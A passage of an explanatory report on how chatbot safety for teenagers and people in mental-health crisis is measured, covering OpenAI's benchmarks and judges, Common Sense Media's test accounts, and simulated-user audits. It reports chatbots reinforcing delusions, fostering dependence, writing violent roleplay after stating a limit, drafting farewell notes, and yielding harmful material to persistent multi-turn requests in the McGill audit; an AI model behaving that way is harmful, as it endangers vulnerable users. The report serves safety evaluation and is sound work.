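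Experts checked the automated judge used in ImpactBench, a set of tests led by researchers at the MIT Media Lab. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, reports that the majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. It also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.667. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the judge and the experts achieved two thirds of the possible improvement over chance.

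OpenAI's addendum contains no such comparison, but its scores show that the judge cannot be failing many good answers. If the judge wrongly failed one good answer in six, even a perfect model would score only about 83%, and the October model scored 93% on mental health. The judge could still be passing many bad answers. If it passed half of them, the true failure rate would be twice the reported one.

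Criteria can also reward things other than quality, such as length. Longer answers have more chances to meet HealthBench's criteria, so OpenAI now subtracts points for length. GPT-5.1 originally scored 64.2 to GPT-5's 63.1, but its answers were about 45% longer. After the correction, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7.

OpenAI's clinicians, whose ratings are the obvious standard for checking an automated judge, agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Such disagreement can make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose each clinician mislabels 15% of answers at random, which would make two of them agree about 75% of the time. If the true share of undesired answers fell from 40% to 4%, the clinicians would report a fall from 43% to 18%, so a true reduction of 90% would look like one of just under 60%. This could explain much of the gap between the clinicians' results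 and the automated judge's.

But clinicians may disagree because they have different views of good care, such as how soon to bring up a hotline with someone who wants to keep talking. The judge then has no single correct label to match, and a score of 97% means the answers followed OpenAI's own rules. Publishing how the clinicians' votes split on each answer would let readers see whether a model fails on clear cases or only on disputed ones.

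The blogger Zvi objects in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's mental-health scores measure only whether the model violated a policy, when what matters most is whether the answer helps or harms the user. A harmless answer can still leave out something important. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports that outside researchers found that chatbots recognise distress well but often fail to refer users to help.

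### What outsiders can rerun

Outsiders cannot repeat the October tests because OpenAI published the scores, the category names and a short description of each new test, but not the conversations or the judge's instructions. The software developer Simon Willison complained of "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain. Privacy is a good reason to withhold conversations from real use, but not the judge's instructions or the number of conversations per category.

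OpenAI released even less about an update in May 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes meant to help ChatGPT notice danger that builds gradually. If one conversation contains signs of a serious risk, a model can write a short "safety summary" for ChatGPT to use in later ones. In internal tests of long single conversations, "safe-response performance" improved by 50% on suicide and self-harm and by 16% on harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively.

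These percentages are ambiguous without the starting scores. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% safe answers to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. The starting score could not have been above 67%, because the result would then exceed 100%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the starting score was at most 50%. Either way, the earlier model must have failed at least a third of these hard cases on suicide and self-harm.

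The safety summaries received an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. Summaries with mostly trivial errors could produce that average, but if the lowest mark is 1, so could a set in which about five out of six were perfect and the rest were badly wrong. The difference matters because a false note about a suicide plan could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations. OpenAI did not publish the distribution of marks or any test conversations that others could use.

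MentalHealthBench is a considerable improvement in this respect. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), published in September, describes it as an open benchmark (a standard test that anyone can use) developed with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts. It covers everyday difficulties as well as emergencies. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated news item, reports that it contains 1,215 invented conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria, an average of just over four per conversation.

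With an open benchmark, outsiders can test other models, repeat the scoring with a different judge, and dispute individual criteria. Researchers have already done some of this with HealthBench. For *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), clinicians reviewed a subset of HealthBench's mental-health conversations, and judges from different companies scored them. But rerunning MentalHealthBench cannot confirm the 92% from October 2025 or the improvements from May 2026, because those results came from different conversations. OpenAI also still makes claims based on its private tests. In September, its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra described the model as safer than its predecessor on challenging requests from real use, but left the figures to a longer document.

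Readers of private test results depend on the people who decide what to report. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson's criticism is a reason to want scores that others can check, though it does not show that any particular score is wrong.

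### What makes a score checkable

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, its guidance on automated tests. The guidance is mainly about measuring what models can do and leaves out tests of how they tend to behave, but much of its advice also applies to safety scores.

The score should come from held-out conversations, which nobody has used to train the model or adjust the test. The Network suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the items for the final result and not looking at them before then. OpenAI's addendum does not specify whether the company kept its test conversations out of training. Public benchmarks are harder to keep out of training because any developer can use them, deliberately or by accident. The publisher could give an outside organisation a second,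 secret set and compare the two scores. A model that did much better on the public conversations was probably trained on them.

The Network also recommends comparing the judge with people on a representative sample. For a safety score, the two useful error rates are how often the judge passes answers that experts reject and how often it fails answers that they accept. When bad answers are rare, overall agreement can hide the difference between these rates, just as overall accuracy can for parental alerts.

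Readers also need to know exactly which version of the model was tested. OpenAI's October comparison does this well because it dates both versions. In later documents, the company warns that the scores for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at launch.

The company should run each conversation several times and report the number of runs. A score of 90% could mean that the model always fails the same tenth of the conversations, or that it fails each conversation one time in ten. In the second case, a user who asked ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

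Repeats and sample sizes also help readers judge whether a change is real. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same conversations and considers only those that one passed and the other failed. Suppose a new model fails 12 conversations that the old one passed, and passes 5 that the old one failed. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 14% of the time. With ten times as many conversations and a split of 120 to 50, the probability would be less than one in a million. OpenAI found that a 5-point drop on sexual content was statistically significant but an 8-point drop on hateful content was not. Different test sizes could explain this, but the company did not publish them.

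Finally, a company should publish the results that got worse. OpenAI often does so. The October addendum shows a small decline in the extremism score, from 93.3% to 92.5%, and a rise in made-up answers on a test of factual questions, from 49% to 52%. But comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a decline over several releases. On self-harm, GPT-5.2 Instant failed 6.4% of the test, GPT-5.3 Instant 11.6% and GPT-5.5 Instant 12.2%. OpenAI reported no significant change between the last two models, although failures had nearly doubled since GPT-5.2 Instant. Comparing each new model with the best earlier one would have shown that increase.

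## Outside tests using ordinary accounts

Anyone can open an account with a chatbot service, pose as a particular kind of user and record what happens. Researchers and campaign groups test services this way because it doesn't need the company's cooperation. They write a script or a character in advance, type the messages into the app as a customer would, and score the results against written criteria. The US Government Accountability Office uses a similar method when it sends investigators with invented identities to apply for public benefits, and it routinely warns that the results cannot be generalised to all applicants.

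These tests cover the whole service, so they can find faults that a test of the model alone cannot. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the October assessment that rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s, gives two examples. While a tester was posing as a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices, the app interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred. An hour into another conversation, about disordered eating, it asked for a star rating on the App Store.

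### The launch promises and the results

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised to place users in the teen version automatically if they stated an age from 13 to 17 or its software estimated that they were under 18. Teenagers would get reminders to take breaks, and reminders steering them towards tutoring when they tried to shortcut their homework. Parents with linked accounts would get additional alerts about eating disorders.

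Common Sense Media had been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts since 13 July, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch, from 25 August to 28 September. It ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each period. A prompt is a single message, so there were far fewer conversations. Most accounts had listed ages of 13 to 17 and kept the default settings.

| Promise or published rule | Result after the launch |
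|---|---|
| No sexual or romantic roleplay | ChatGPT refused explicit requests, as it had before |
| No first-person violent roleplay | ChatGPT sometimes stated the limit and then wrote the scene |
| No implied feelings or encouragement of dependence | Answers to 168 prompts on friendship and similar subjects were mostly the same as before |
| Homework reminders | A reminder appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments |
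| Break reminders | Testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts |
| Alerts to linked parents | Testers received two, both on an account used for long-running tests |
| Automatic placement in the teen version | No account registered to an adult switched |

Several protections worked well. ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. It refused to help a tester hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother, and it recognised dangerous physical symptoms. Clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and the hotlines it named were current.

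Whether some of the replies count as failures depends on how strictly one reads OpenAI's rules. Common Sense Media objected to phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm glad you told me" because they imply mental states, but many people would consider them ordinary politeness. Another reply is much harder to defend. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, the chatbot acknowledged the concern and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It had given the same answer before the launch.

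### Missed crisis referrals

Before the test, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource. Testers entered the prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and checked what each reply offered.

| Share of replies to the 201 prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
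| Referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to general medical help | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Common Sense Media's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the 26% of replies after the launch (about 52 of 201) that did none of the first three things. Only about 12 of the 201 replies failed to suggest talking to a trusted adult, so at least 40 of the 52 did. This advice is useful for many teenagers, but much less so for one whose parent is the source of the danger.

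The rise in missed referrals from 23% to 26% amounts to about six replies, which could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is more convincing because it was concentrated in a few subjects. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression, from 64% to 32% on psychosis, and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use.

Common Sense Media calls the launch a "natural experiment", but it had no control group. The organization acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, in which case the teen settings may not have caused the fall in hotline referrals. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped test this. If referrals had fallen equally on those accounts, the likely cause would be the model or another change that affected everyone.

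#### The 95% threshold

Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets a minimum of 95% for "detecting clear crisis disclosures". ChatGPT missed this threshold on three of the five severe harms that the group calls Red Lines: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis and mania. After the launch, it gave some resource in 88% of replies on suicide and self-harm and 83% on eating disorders. It had also missed the threshold before the launch.

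The assessment measured whether the reply named a crisis resource, not whether ChatGPT detected the crisis. A reply that acknowledges the danger and urges the teenager to tell a parent at once can still count as a miss. The threshold also doesn't penalise unnecessary referrals, so a chatbot that named a hotline in every conversation would pass. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the psychiatrists thought none was needed. Common Sense Media argues that "vigilance rather than precision" is the right standard when a miss can be fatal. That is reasonable for a threshold, but the results should also include the rate of unnecessary referrals, because teenagers may learn to ignore a hotline that appears in every conversation.

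Small samples also make a 95% threshold hard to apply. If ChatGPT passed 35 of only 40 prompts on a subject (88%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 96%, so the true rate could just meet the threshold. Common Sense Media did not calculate how often its scorers agreed, which adds some uncertainty. Whether a reply "implies feelings" is harder to score consistently than whether it names a hotline.

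### The dispute over parental alerts

Common Sense Media tested the alerts in two ways. In a dedicated test, it opened more than a dozen free accounts with no earlier chats and linked each to a parent's account. Testers played one suicidal teenager, one who was self-harming and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and in each one the tester explicitly disclosed the problem within the first few exchanges. No parent's account received an alert.

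Testers did receive four alerts during the broader testing, which ran for weeks on other accounts. Two came before the launch, in 990 prompts on one account, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, in 450 prompts on a different account, each within an hour of testing the relevant subject. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is.

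The assessment's own dates weaken that inference. The self-harm alert after the launch is dated 28 August, three days after that round of testing began, so the account did not have weeks of history unless the testers had used it earlier. The eating-disorder alert is dated 11 September, the day after OpenAI switched on alerts of that kind. The account could hardly have received one sooner, however long its history.

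The accounts in the dedicated test were also free and newly linked, while the ones that produced alerts were paid and had been in use for longer. History may still matter, but the test cannot separate its effect from the effects of payment and time since linking.

Press reports of two alerts in 450 prompts also make the system look worse than the evidence justifies. The psychiatrists judged that 251 of those prompts warranted a crisis resource, but the prompts covered many conditions for which OpenAI has never promised an alert. One alert can reasonably cover several messages about the same danger. Still, neither alert was repeated while the conversations continued, which is a concern because a parent might take the silence to mean that the danger had passed.

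#### OpenAI's objection

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes OpenAI's main reply, that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said more firmly that the researchers "didn't wait long enough to activate the linked accounts". OpenAI says the delay comes from checks that prevent a teenager's account from being linked to the wrong adult. A representative told Tech Times UK that linking can take several hours but "is often much faster".

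When OpenAI reviewed a draft of the assessment, it told Common Sense Media that alerts take about three hours to activate after accounts are linked. The group then checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. The delay could well explain some of the missing alerts, but Tom Siegel, who leads the group's Youth AI Safety Institute, told NPR that several accounts past the activation period still produced none.

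If five valid, independent test accounts produced no alert, that would rule out a recall above 45% with 95% confidence. Twelve would lower the limit to 22%. Even a handful of valid tests without an alert would therefore be evidence that OpenAI misses many cases, at least for new free accounts with explicit disclosures.

Common Sense Media could strengthen its case by publishing when each account was linked, when each conversation began and when each serious disclosure occurred. The objection still applies if an account was linked for four hours in total but the conversation took place in the first hour. Tests of alerts about eating disorders also need dates, because any test before 10 September could not have succeeded.

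OpenAI's objection does not account for every problem, since a linking delay of a few hours cannot explain an alert that arrived three days late. The delay is also part of the service that parents use, and a parent might link accounts because they fear for their child's safety that night. OpenAI mentioned the delay on its help page only after the test.

OpenAI could settle much of the dispute from its own records. If Common Sense Media identified the accounts and agreed to disclosure, OpenAI could show when each account's link became active, whether the detector flagged the conversation, and whether a reviewer rejected it, which matters because a failure at each step needs a different fix.

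#### A fairer test

If alerts depend on history, a fair test has to vary the history and keep everything else the same. Testers could prepare three groups of accounts: new ones, ones with several weeks of homework and everyday chat, and ones with several weeks of conversations about distress. All would have the same payment plan and have been linked for at least a day. Testers would then enter the same disclosure in each account and watch for alerts for a week rather than an hour.

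Twenty accounts per group would be enough to reveal a large difference. If 2 of the 20 accounts with a homework history produced an alert, compared with 12 of the 20 with a history of distress, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The homework group is the most important, since many teenagers will have used ChatGPT for months before they first mention a crisis. A fourth group, with sad or morbid conversations that did not warrant an alert, would give a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate.

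The sixty invented crises in such a test would take up some of the time of OpenAI's reviewers, which might delay their response to a real teenager. Spreading the disclosures over several weeks would reduce this risk.

Common Sense Media states that OpenAI has not published the feature-level safety data outsiders would need to check its launch claims. In late November, OpenAI's help page on parental controls gave neither the share of true cases that lead to an alert nor the share of alerts that are mistaken. Torney and Radesky had already asked on launch day how often the system fails to send an alert when it should. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can write the alert promise in the checkable form described earlier.

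### Age prediction

Teenagers who register as adults get the teen version of ChatGPT only if OpenAI's software recognises them as teenagers. The software uses signals such as the subjects a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed.

To test it, Common Sense Media opened several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and used them as young teenagers might. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, about topics such as puberty, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission. Eventually they said they were 13. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026) reports that the chatbot replied with a remark about how people develop "at 13", but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

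OpenAI told Fried that the system deliberately relies on several signals rather than accepting a stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. The test ended after one week, so the accounts might still have switched later, but it shows that a child can state their age repeatedly and remain in the adult version for several days. The August announcement did not warn parents of this. It said that users who "state their age" as 13 to 17 are placed in the teen version automatically, so a parent might have expected a statement in the chat to count.

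OpenAI has a good reason for caution, because a middle-school teacher and a 13-year-old may well ask about the same homework. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and if 900 million of them were adults, wrongly classifying 1% would put nine million adults in the teen version until they proved their age. But OpenAI could be cautious about changing an account permanently and still act quickly on a clear statement of age. OpenAI says it already gives users some extra protection while it predicts their age. Common Sense Media saw no change, but it did not report trying the same prompts on accounts that showed no signs of youth, which might have revealed a subtle one.

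A better test would run for at least three weeks and include both adult and teenage characters. It would report the share of teenagers recognised, how long this took, and the share of adults misclassified. Testers could estimate these rates only for their own characters. OpenAI could measure them on a sample of users whose ages it had verified, though people who agree to verification may differ from those who lie about their age. Common Sense Media found such figures missing, along with other safety data, in October.

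### OpenAI's figures from real use

In reply to the assessment, OpenAI cited a rise in hotline displays. This rise and the testers' result could both be true. The testers gave each prompt equal weight, but teenagers raise some subjects more often than others. If many more of them ask about drugs than about psychosis, the rise on substance use could outweigh the falls on other subjects. OpenAI may also be counting crisis panels that appear outside the reply, whereas the testers scored the replies. Publishing the share of conversations on each subject that displayed a hotline would show whether the two findings conflict.

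OpenAI also released figures on how long teenagers use the service. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, gives three of them. On average, teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on the teen version, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. In nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, the teenager took a break or stopped within five minutes.

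The last figure doesn't show that the reminders work, because many conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. OpenAI could test this by withholding the reminder from a random group of eligible conversations and comparing how many in each group end within five minutes. The average of 15 minutes is also a poor measure of use by the small group most at risk of dependence. If 1% of teenagers used ChatGPT for five hours a day and the other 99% for ten minutes, the average would still be under 13 minutes. Even 2% is a lot of people when the total number of teenagers is very large.

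Common Sense Media's testers saw two reminders, both in single conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions split across several chats. This suggests the feature tracks the length of a chat rather than the time a teenager spends in the app, a design fault that OpenAI's averages could not have revealed.

### Tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harm, also tests chatbots by posing as users. FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* covers one of its earlier tests of ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that conversations can start harmless and "shift into more sensitive territory", and that its work was continuing. The outlet noted that nobody knew how many real teenagers had received dangerous advice.

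CCDH's *Safety Not Found* (November 2026) classed 41% of responses as harmful. The same limit applies to this figure, which describes answers to the prompts CCDH chose and would have been different with a harder or easier set.

A chatbot company may publish a much better refusal score than outside testers find, and both results may be correct. The two tests may use different prompts, account settings or definitions of harm. A reply that declines the main request but adds a dangerous detail could count as a refusal in one test and as harmful in the other. A tester who repeats a request also gives the chatbot more chances to comply. To find out whether the company's score is misleading, someone would have to run both sets of prompts through the same accounts and score all the replies by the same rules.

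CCDH and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots on violence, with results published in March 2026. Testing several services, rather than one, can show whether a failure is avoidable. If nine chatbots give dangerous help and the tenth refuses while still answering harmless questions, the nine companies cannot easily argue that the problem has no solution. Common Sense Media makes a similar comparison with mental-health apps designed for teenagers, where explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. It accepts that a much larger, global service may need a different mechanism.

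### What a recorded failure proves

A test account can prove that a failure occurs, and state lawsuits have drawn on such tests. Testers who record the account's settings, the date and the exact messages can also show that a company broke a specific promise under those conditions. For example, ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments in the homework test, so a parent who expected the reminder to stop it from doing homework would have been wrong, even if the average teenager uses ChatGPT differently.

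No number of scripted prompts can show how often real users meet a failure, because testers choose the subjects, the wording and how hard to push. Common Sense Media's characters disclosed more in a few minutes than many teenagers would in months, which should have made them easier to detect. Real teenagers may hint, joke or change the subject, so the service could do worse with them, but most never raise these subjects at all. Estimating how many users are affected requires the failure rate for each kind of conversation and a count of how often that kind occurs, which only the provider can make.

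The tests also leave out many kinds of users and features. Common Sense Media's accounts were all based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and testers did not try voice mode, image generation or group chats. Good results on one account may not hold for another country, language or feature.

#### Changing versions

OpenAI released some of the teen features more than four weeks after announcing them and did not tell parents when each went live. Two people testing the same promise in the same month could therefore have reached opposite conclusions, both correct at the time of testing. The assessment is good evidence about July to September 2026, but OpenAI has since released newer models, so someone would have to repeat the tests to find out whether the failures remain. The repeat should include new prompts on the same subjects, because a company can correct its answers to published examples without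 fixing the general problem.

#### Funding and campaigning

Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, but says it retains full editorial control. A funder would be unlikely to want a rating of "unacceptable risk". The group's campaigning creates the opposite incentive. In the article announcing the results, Fowler called on OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until the company can show that its protections work. A group making that demand has reason to emphasise failures, such as the 26% of missed referrals, over improvements, such as the rise in replies suggesting a trusted adult, though it published both.

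These incentives affect the rating more than the counts, because deciding whether 74% deserves the label "unacceptable" takes much more interpretation than checking whether a reply contains a hotline number. Common Sense Media acknowledges that its ratings reflect judgement rather than a formula. Letting OpenAI review the facts before publication also helped, because it revealed the linking delay, but a review before the tests would have been more useful.

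#### Account bans

Consumer terms of use commonly require accurate registration details and forbid attempts to bypass safety measures. A tester who registers as a fictional 13-year-old and tests a chatbot's limits may break both rules, and the company can close the account. This gives the company some control over who can test its chatbot, even if it never uses that power against critics.

Alerts to parents about violent conversations are hard to test from an ordinary account. Until OpenAI began adding notices for temporary suspensions and ended conversations, it alerted parents only when it permanently closed the teenager's account, so a tester had to get an account banned to check the alert. OpenAI describes these alerts as "designed to be narrow" and excludes fiction, gaming and general anger, so an obviously staged conversation might not trigger one. If the company promised in writing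 not to penalise testers who register their accounts with it, they would no longer risk a ban, but the company would know which accounts to treat well. Testers could avoid this by leaving the list with a third party and revealing it only after the test.

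## Simulated users, in the app and in the model behind it

People typing test messages by hand can hold only a limited number of conversations with an app, so researchers who want thousands of long ones have a language model play the user. They give it a description of a person, such as a man who has barely slept for a week and is about to put his savings into an invention. The model writes his first message and answers the chatbot's replies in character for ten or twenty turns, each with one message and one reply. An automated judge then scores the conversation.

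Researchers can test many versions of a chatbot with the same simulated user, so differences in the scores are less likely to come from differences between users. The simulated user reacts to what each version writes, so the conversations differ. This is an advantage over replaying real conversations, where the new model writes only the last reply. For example, if a chatbot praises a simulated user's invention in its third reply, the user can become more excited, and the test records what the chatbot does next.

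Most of these tests reach the model through the API, which is faster and cheaper than using the app. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent at most 150 messages every three hours to the web versions of three chatbots, to stay within usage limits and avoid looking like a bot. At that pace, half a million messages would take more than a year. But people use the app, so an API test is evidence about their experience only if the API and the app behave alike.

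### Transluce's evaluation

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a test of this kind on 31 August 2026. Its 157 simulated users showed signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania, and many were designed to be difficult cases. They held more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about ten turns each, with 77 model variants from eight developers.

Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of them have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The rest are less clear-cut. One example is helping with a story about suicide when the details suggest that the user is writing about their own death.

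To make its simulated users realistic, Transluce needed to know how people in distress write to chatbots. According to Axios' *Study*, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce adjusted its simulated users to match these patterns. It has published a dataset describing this real use, the test transcripts, the descriptions of the simulated users and the scoring rules, so outsiders can dispute individual verdicts.

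This is a sensible way to protect privacy, but the patterns describe only users of ChatGPT and Claude. People may write differently to Gemini or DeepSeek. If the companies' software missed people who only hinted at their distress, the patterns would leave them out too.

#### Fewer delusions, but help with dangerous tasks

GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of Transluce's simulated conversations. The newest models ranged from about 2% to 36%. Transluce also found almost no cases in which newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models connected users with human support more often. The test set included many difficult cases, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use.

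The remaining failures often occur when a model treats a user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still help with creative writing that may be about the user's own suicide, and occasionally help write farewell notes to relatives. Axios reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply, for example when a chatbot urges the user to seek support but still supplies the requested text. The audit of Ash would have counted that reply as a success.

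#### The app comparison

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study how their apps differ from the API. Transluce found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the apps than through the API. It has published the template for the contracts that gave it access.

This result is reassuring for researchers who use the API, but less so for anyone who assumed that the app's extra layers would correct the model's mistakes. However, "not generally safer" describes an overall tendency, which could hold if every app matched its API or if some apps were much safer and others much worse. The exception for banners also matters because a banner may be the only crisis resource a user sees.

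Transluce warns that the comparison with older models may not reflect what people experienced when they used those models in the companies' apps. The apps no longer offer them, so the testers could reach them only through the API.

### GPT-4o in ChatGPT

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app and through the API. The researchers took 14 opening messages about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience from an existing test called SpiralBench. They used each message to start four 20-turn conversations, one with each model in the app and one with each through the API. A language model, Kimi K2, played the user. For the app conversations, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two research assistants scored the replies in all 56 conversations for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion,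 and four helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app. It suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app, though such a ratio can be very large when one number is close to zero. With GPT-5 the gap was much smaller, and the app did worse than the API.

An API test would therefore have exaggerated the improvement between the two models. Harmful behaviour fell by about two thirds from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in the app, but these results imply a fall of more than 80% through the API. The drop that Transluce measured from the older models it tested may likewise be larger than the one app users experienced.

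Conversation length also affected the comparison. In the app, the two models suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so mostly early on, peaking at the fourth turn, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. A test that stopped after five turns would have made GPT-4o look better.

#### The API that reversed

SpiralBench's developer tested GPT-5 through the API in mid-August 2025 and found roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues used the same 14 openings and API name and found a similar imbalance towards helpful behaviour.

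The API name was "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI provides so that developers can evaluate the model in ChatGPT. The reversal may reflect the 3 October update to ChatGPT's default model. If so, the outside test supports OpenAI's claim that the model improved, and anyone who quoted the August result in October would have been describing a model no longer in use, even if they named the product and the API correctly.

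With only 14 conversations in each condition, moderate differences could be due to chance. The human graders' overall scores correlated at 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Graders who pasted the messages into the app themselves knew which version they were grading. However, the main results stayed the same when GPT-5 did the grading.

### The McGill audit

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI for McGill University in Montreal. They simulated a determined user, rather than one in distress, who tried over several turns to obtain material that a proposed Canadian law classes as harmful, such as incitement to violence or content that encourages children to harm themselves. The researchers ran the tests in English and French, and counted an attempt as successful only if the chatbot's answer was both specific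 and convincing.

| Service | Successful attempts through the API | Successful attempts in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% |

Claude resisted well by both routes, and only 2% of attempts succeeded through its API.

Each percentage comes from about 60 attempts. Gemini's two figures differ by about three attempts, which could easily be chance. ChatGPT's differ by about 14, which is harder to attribute to chance, but the app and the API ran different models. The researchers tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, while the app mostly served the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the more capable GPT-5.5. Steel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the app's protections or the different model made ChatGPT safer. They also reached the API through OpenRouter, a broker that passes messages on to many companies'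 models, so its routing could have affected the results.

Meta AI's low rate comes from a filter that blocks harmful requests before the model can answer. The researchers call the filter blunt. They counted only harmful answers, so blocking a worried parent's question about self-harm would not have worsened Meta AI's result.

### Where the three tests agree

Kirgis et al. and the McGill audit found large differences between some apps and their APIs, whereas Transluce found no general safety advantage for the apps. Each team's choice of services explains most of this apparent conflict.

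The gaps that Kirgis and colleagues and the McGill audit found do not contradict Transluce's results. GPT-4o, which produced the largest gap for Kirgis and colleagues, had left ChatGPT by the time Transluce compared the apps. The McGill audit's best example of a protective filter was Meta AI, but Meta was not one of the three companies that gave Transluce access for its comparison. For those three companies' services, the audit found that Gemini's app was no safer than its API, that Claude did well in both, and that a different model might explain ChatGPT's gap. GPT-5 did slightly worse in the app than through the API.

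The subject probably matters as well. A filter can look for requests that are unacceptable whoever makes them. It is much harder to filter out excessive agreement with a man who believes his neighbours are watching him, because no single message has to break a rule. A filter like Meta AI's might therefore stop nearly all the requests in the McGill audit but do little to stop the app from agreeing with delusions. Researchers could check this by testing both kinds of simulated user on the same app in the same week.

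In all three tests, models differed more from each other than an app typically differed from its API. In the McGill audit, the choice between Claude and Gemini affected the results far more than the choice between app and API. But either the app or the API can score better, so no fixed adjustment can correct an API score.

#### Differences without a crisis

Apps and APIs also perform differently on ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues sent identical questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the app and the API, within seconds of each other, and repeated each question five times. The questions tested general knowledge and reasoning, social bias, and sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and the answers were more consistent.

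The tests were not separated by the kind of delay that complicates the GPT-5 results, but the researchers could not confirm that the app and the API used exactly the same version of each model. They then tried to make the API behave like the app by adding hidden instructions that people have attributed to the apps and by changing settings such as how long the model reasons. These changes did not reliably close the gap, so outsiders cannot rely on the API to reproduce the app's behavior.

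A gap of 3.4 points would hardly matter for a model that reinforces delusions in 36% of conversations, but it could more than double the number of failures for a model with a rate of 2%. The researchers asked each question in a new chat, so their result does not show whether the gap grows during a long conversation. They tested ChatGPT on the Enterprise plan, which is sold to organisations, so the version most people use could behave differently.

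### The dispute over voting answers

Companies can challenge an unwelcome test result by pointing to differences between an app and its API. In November 2026, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. About a third of Claude's October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the API. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version.

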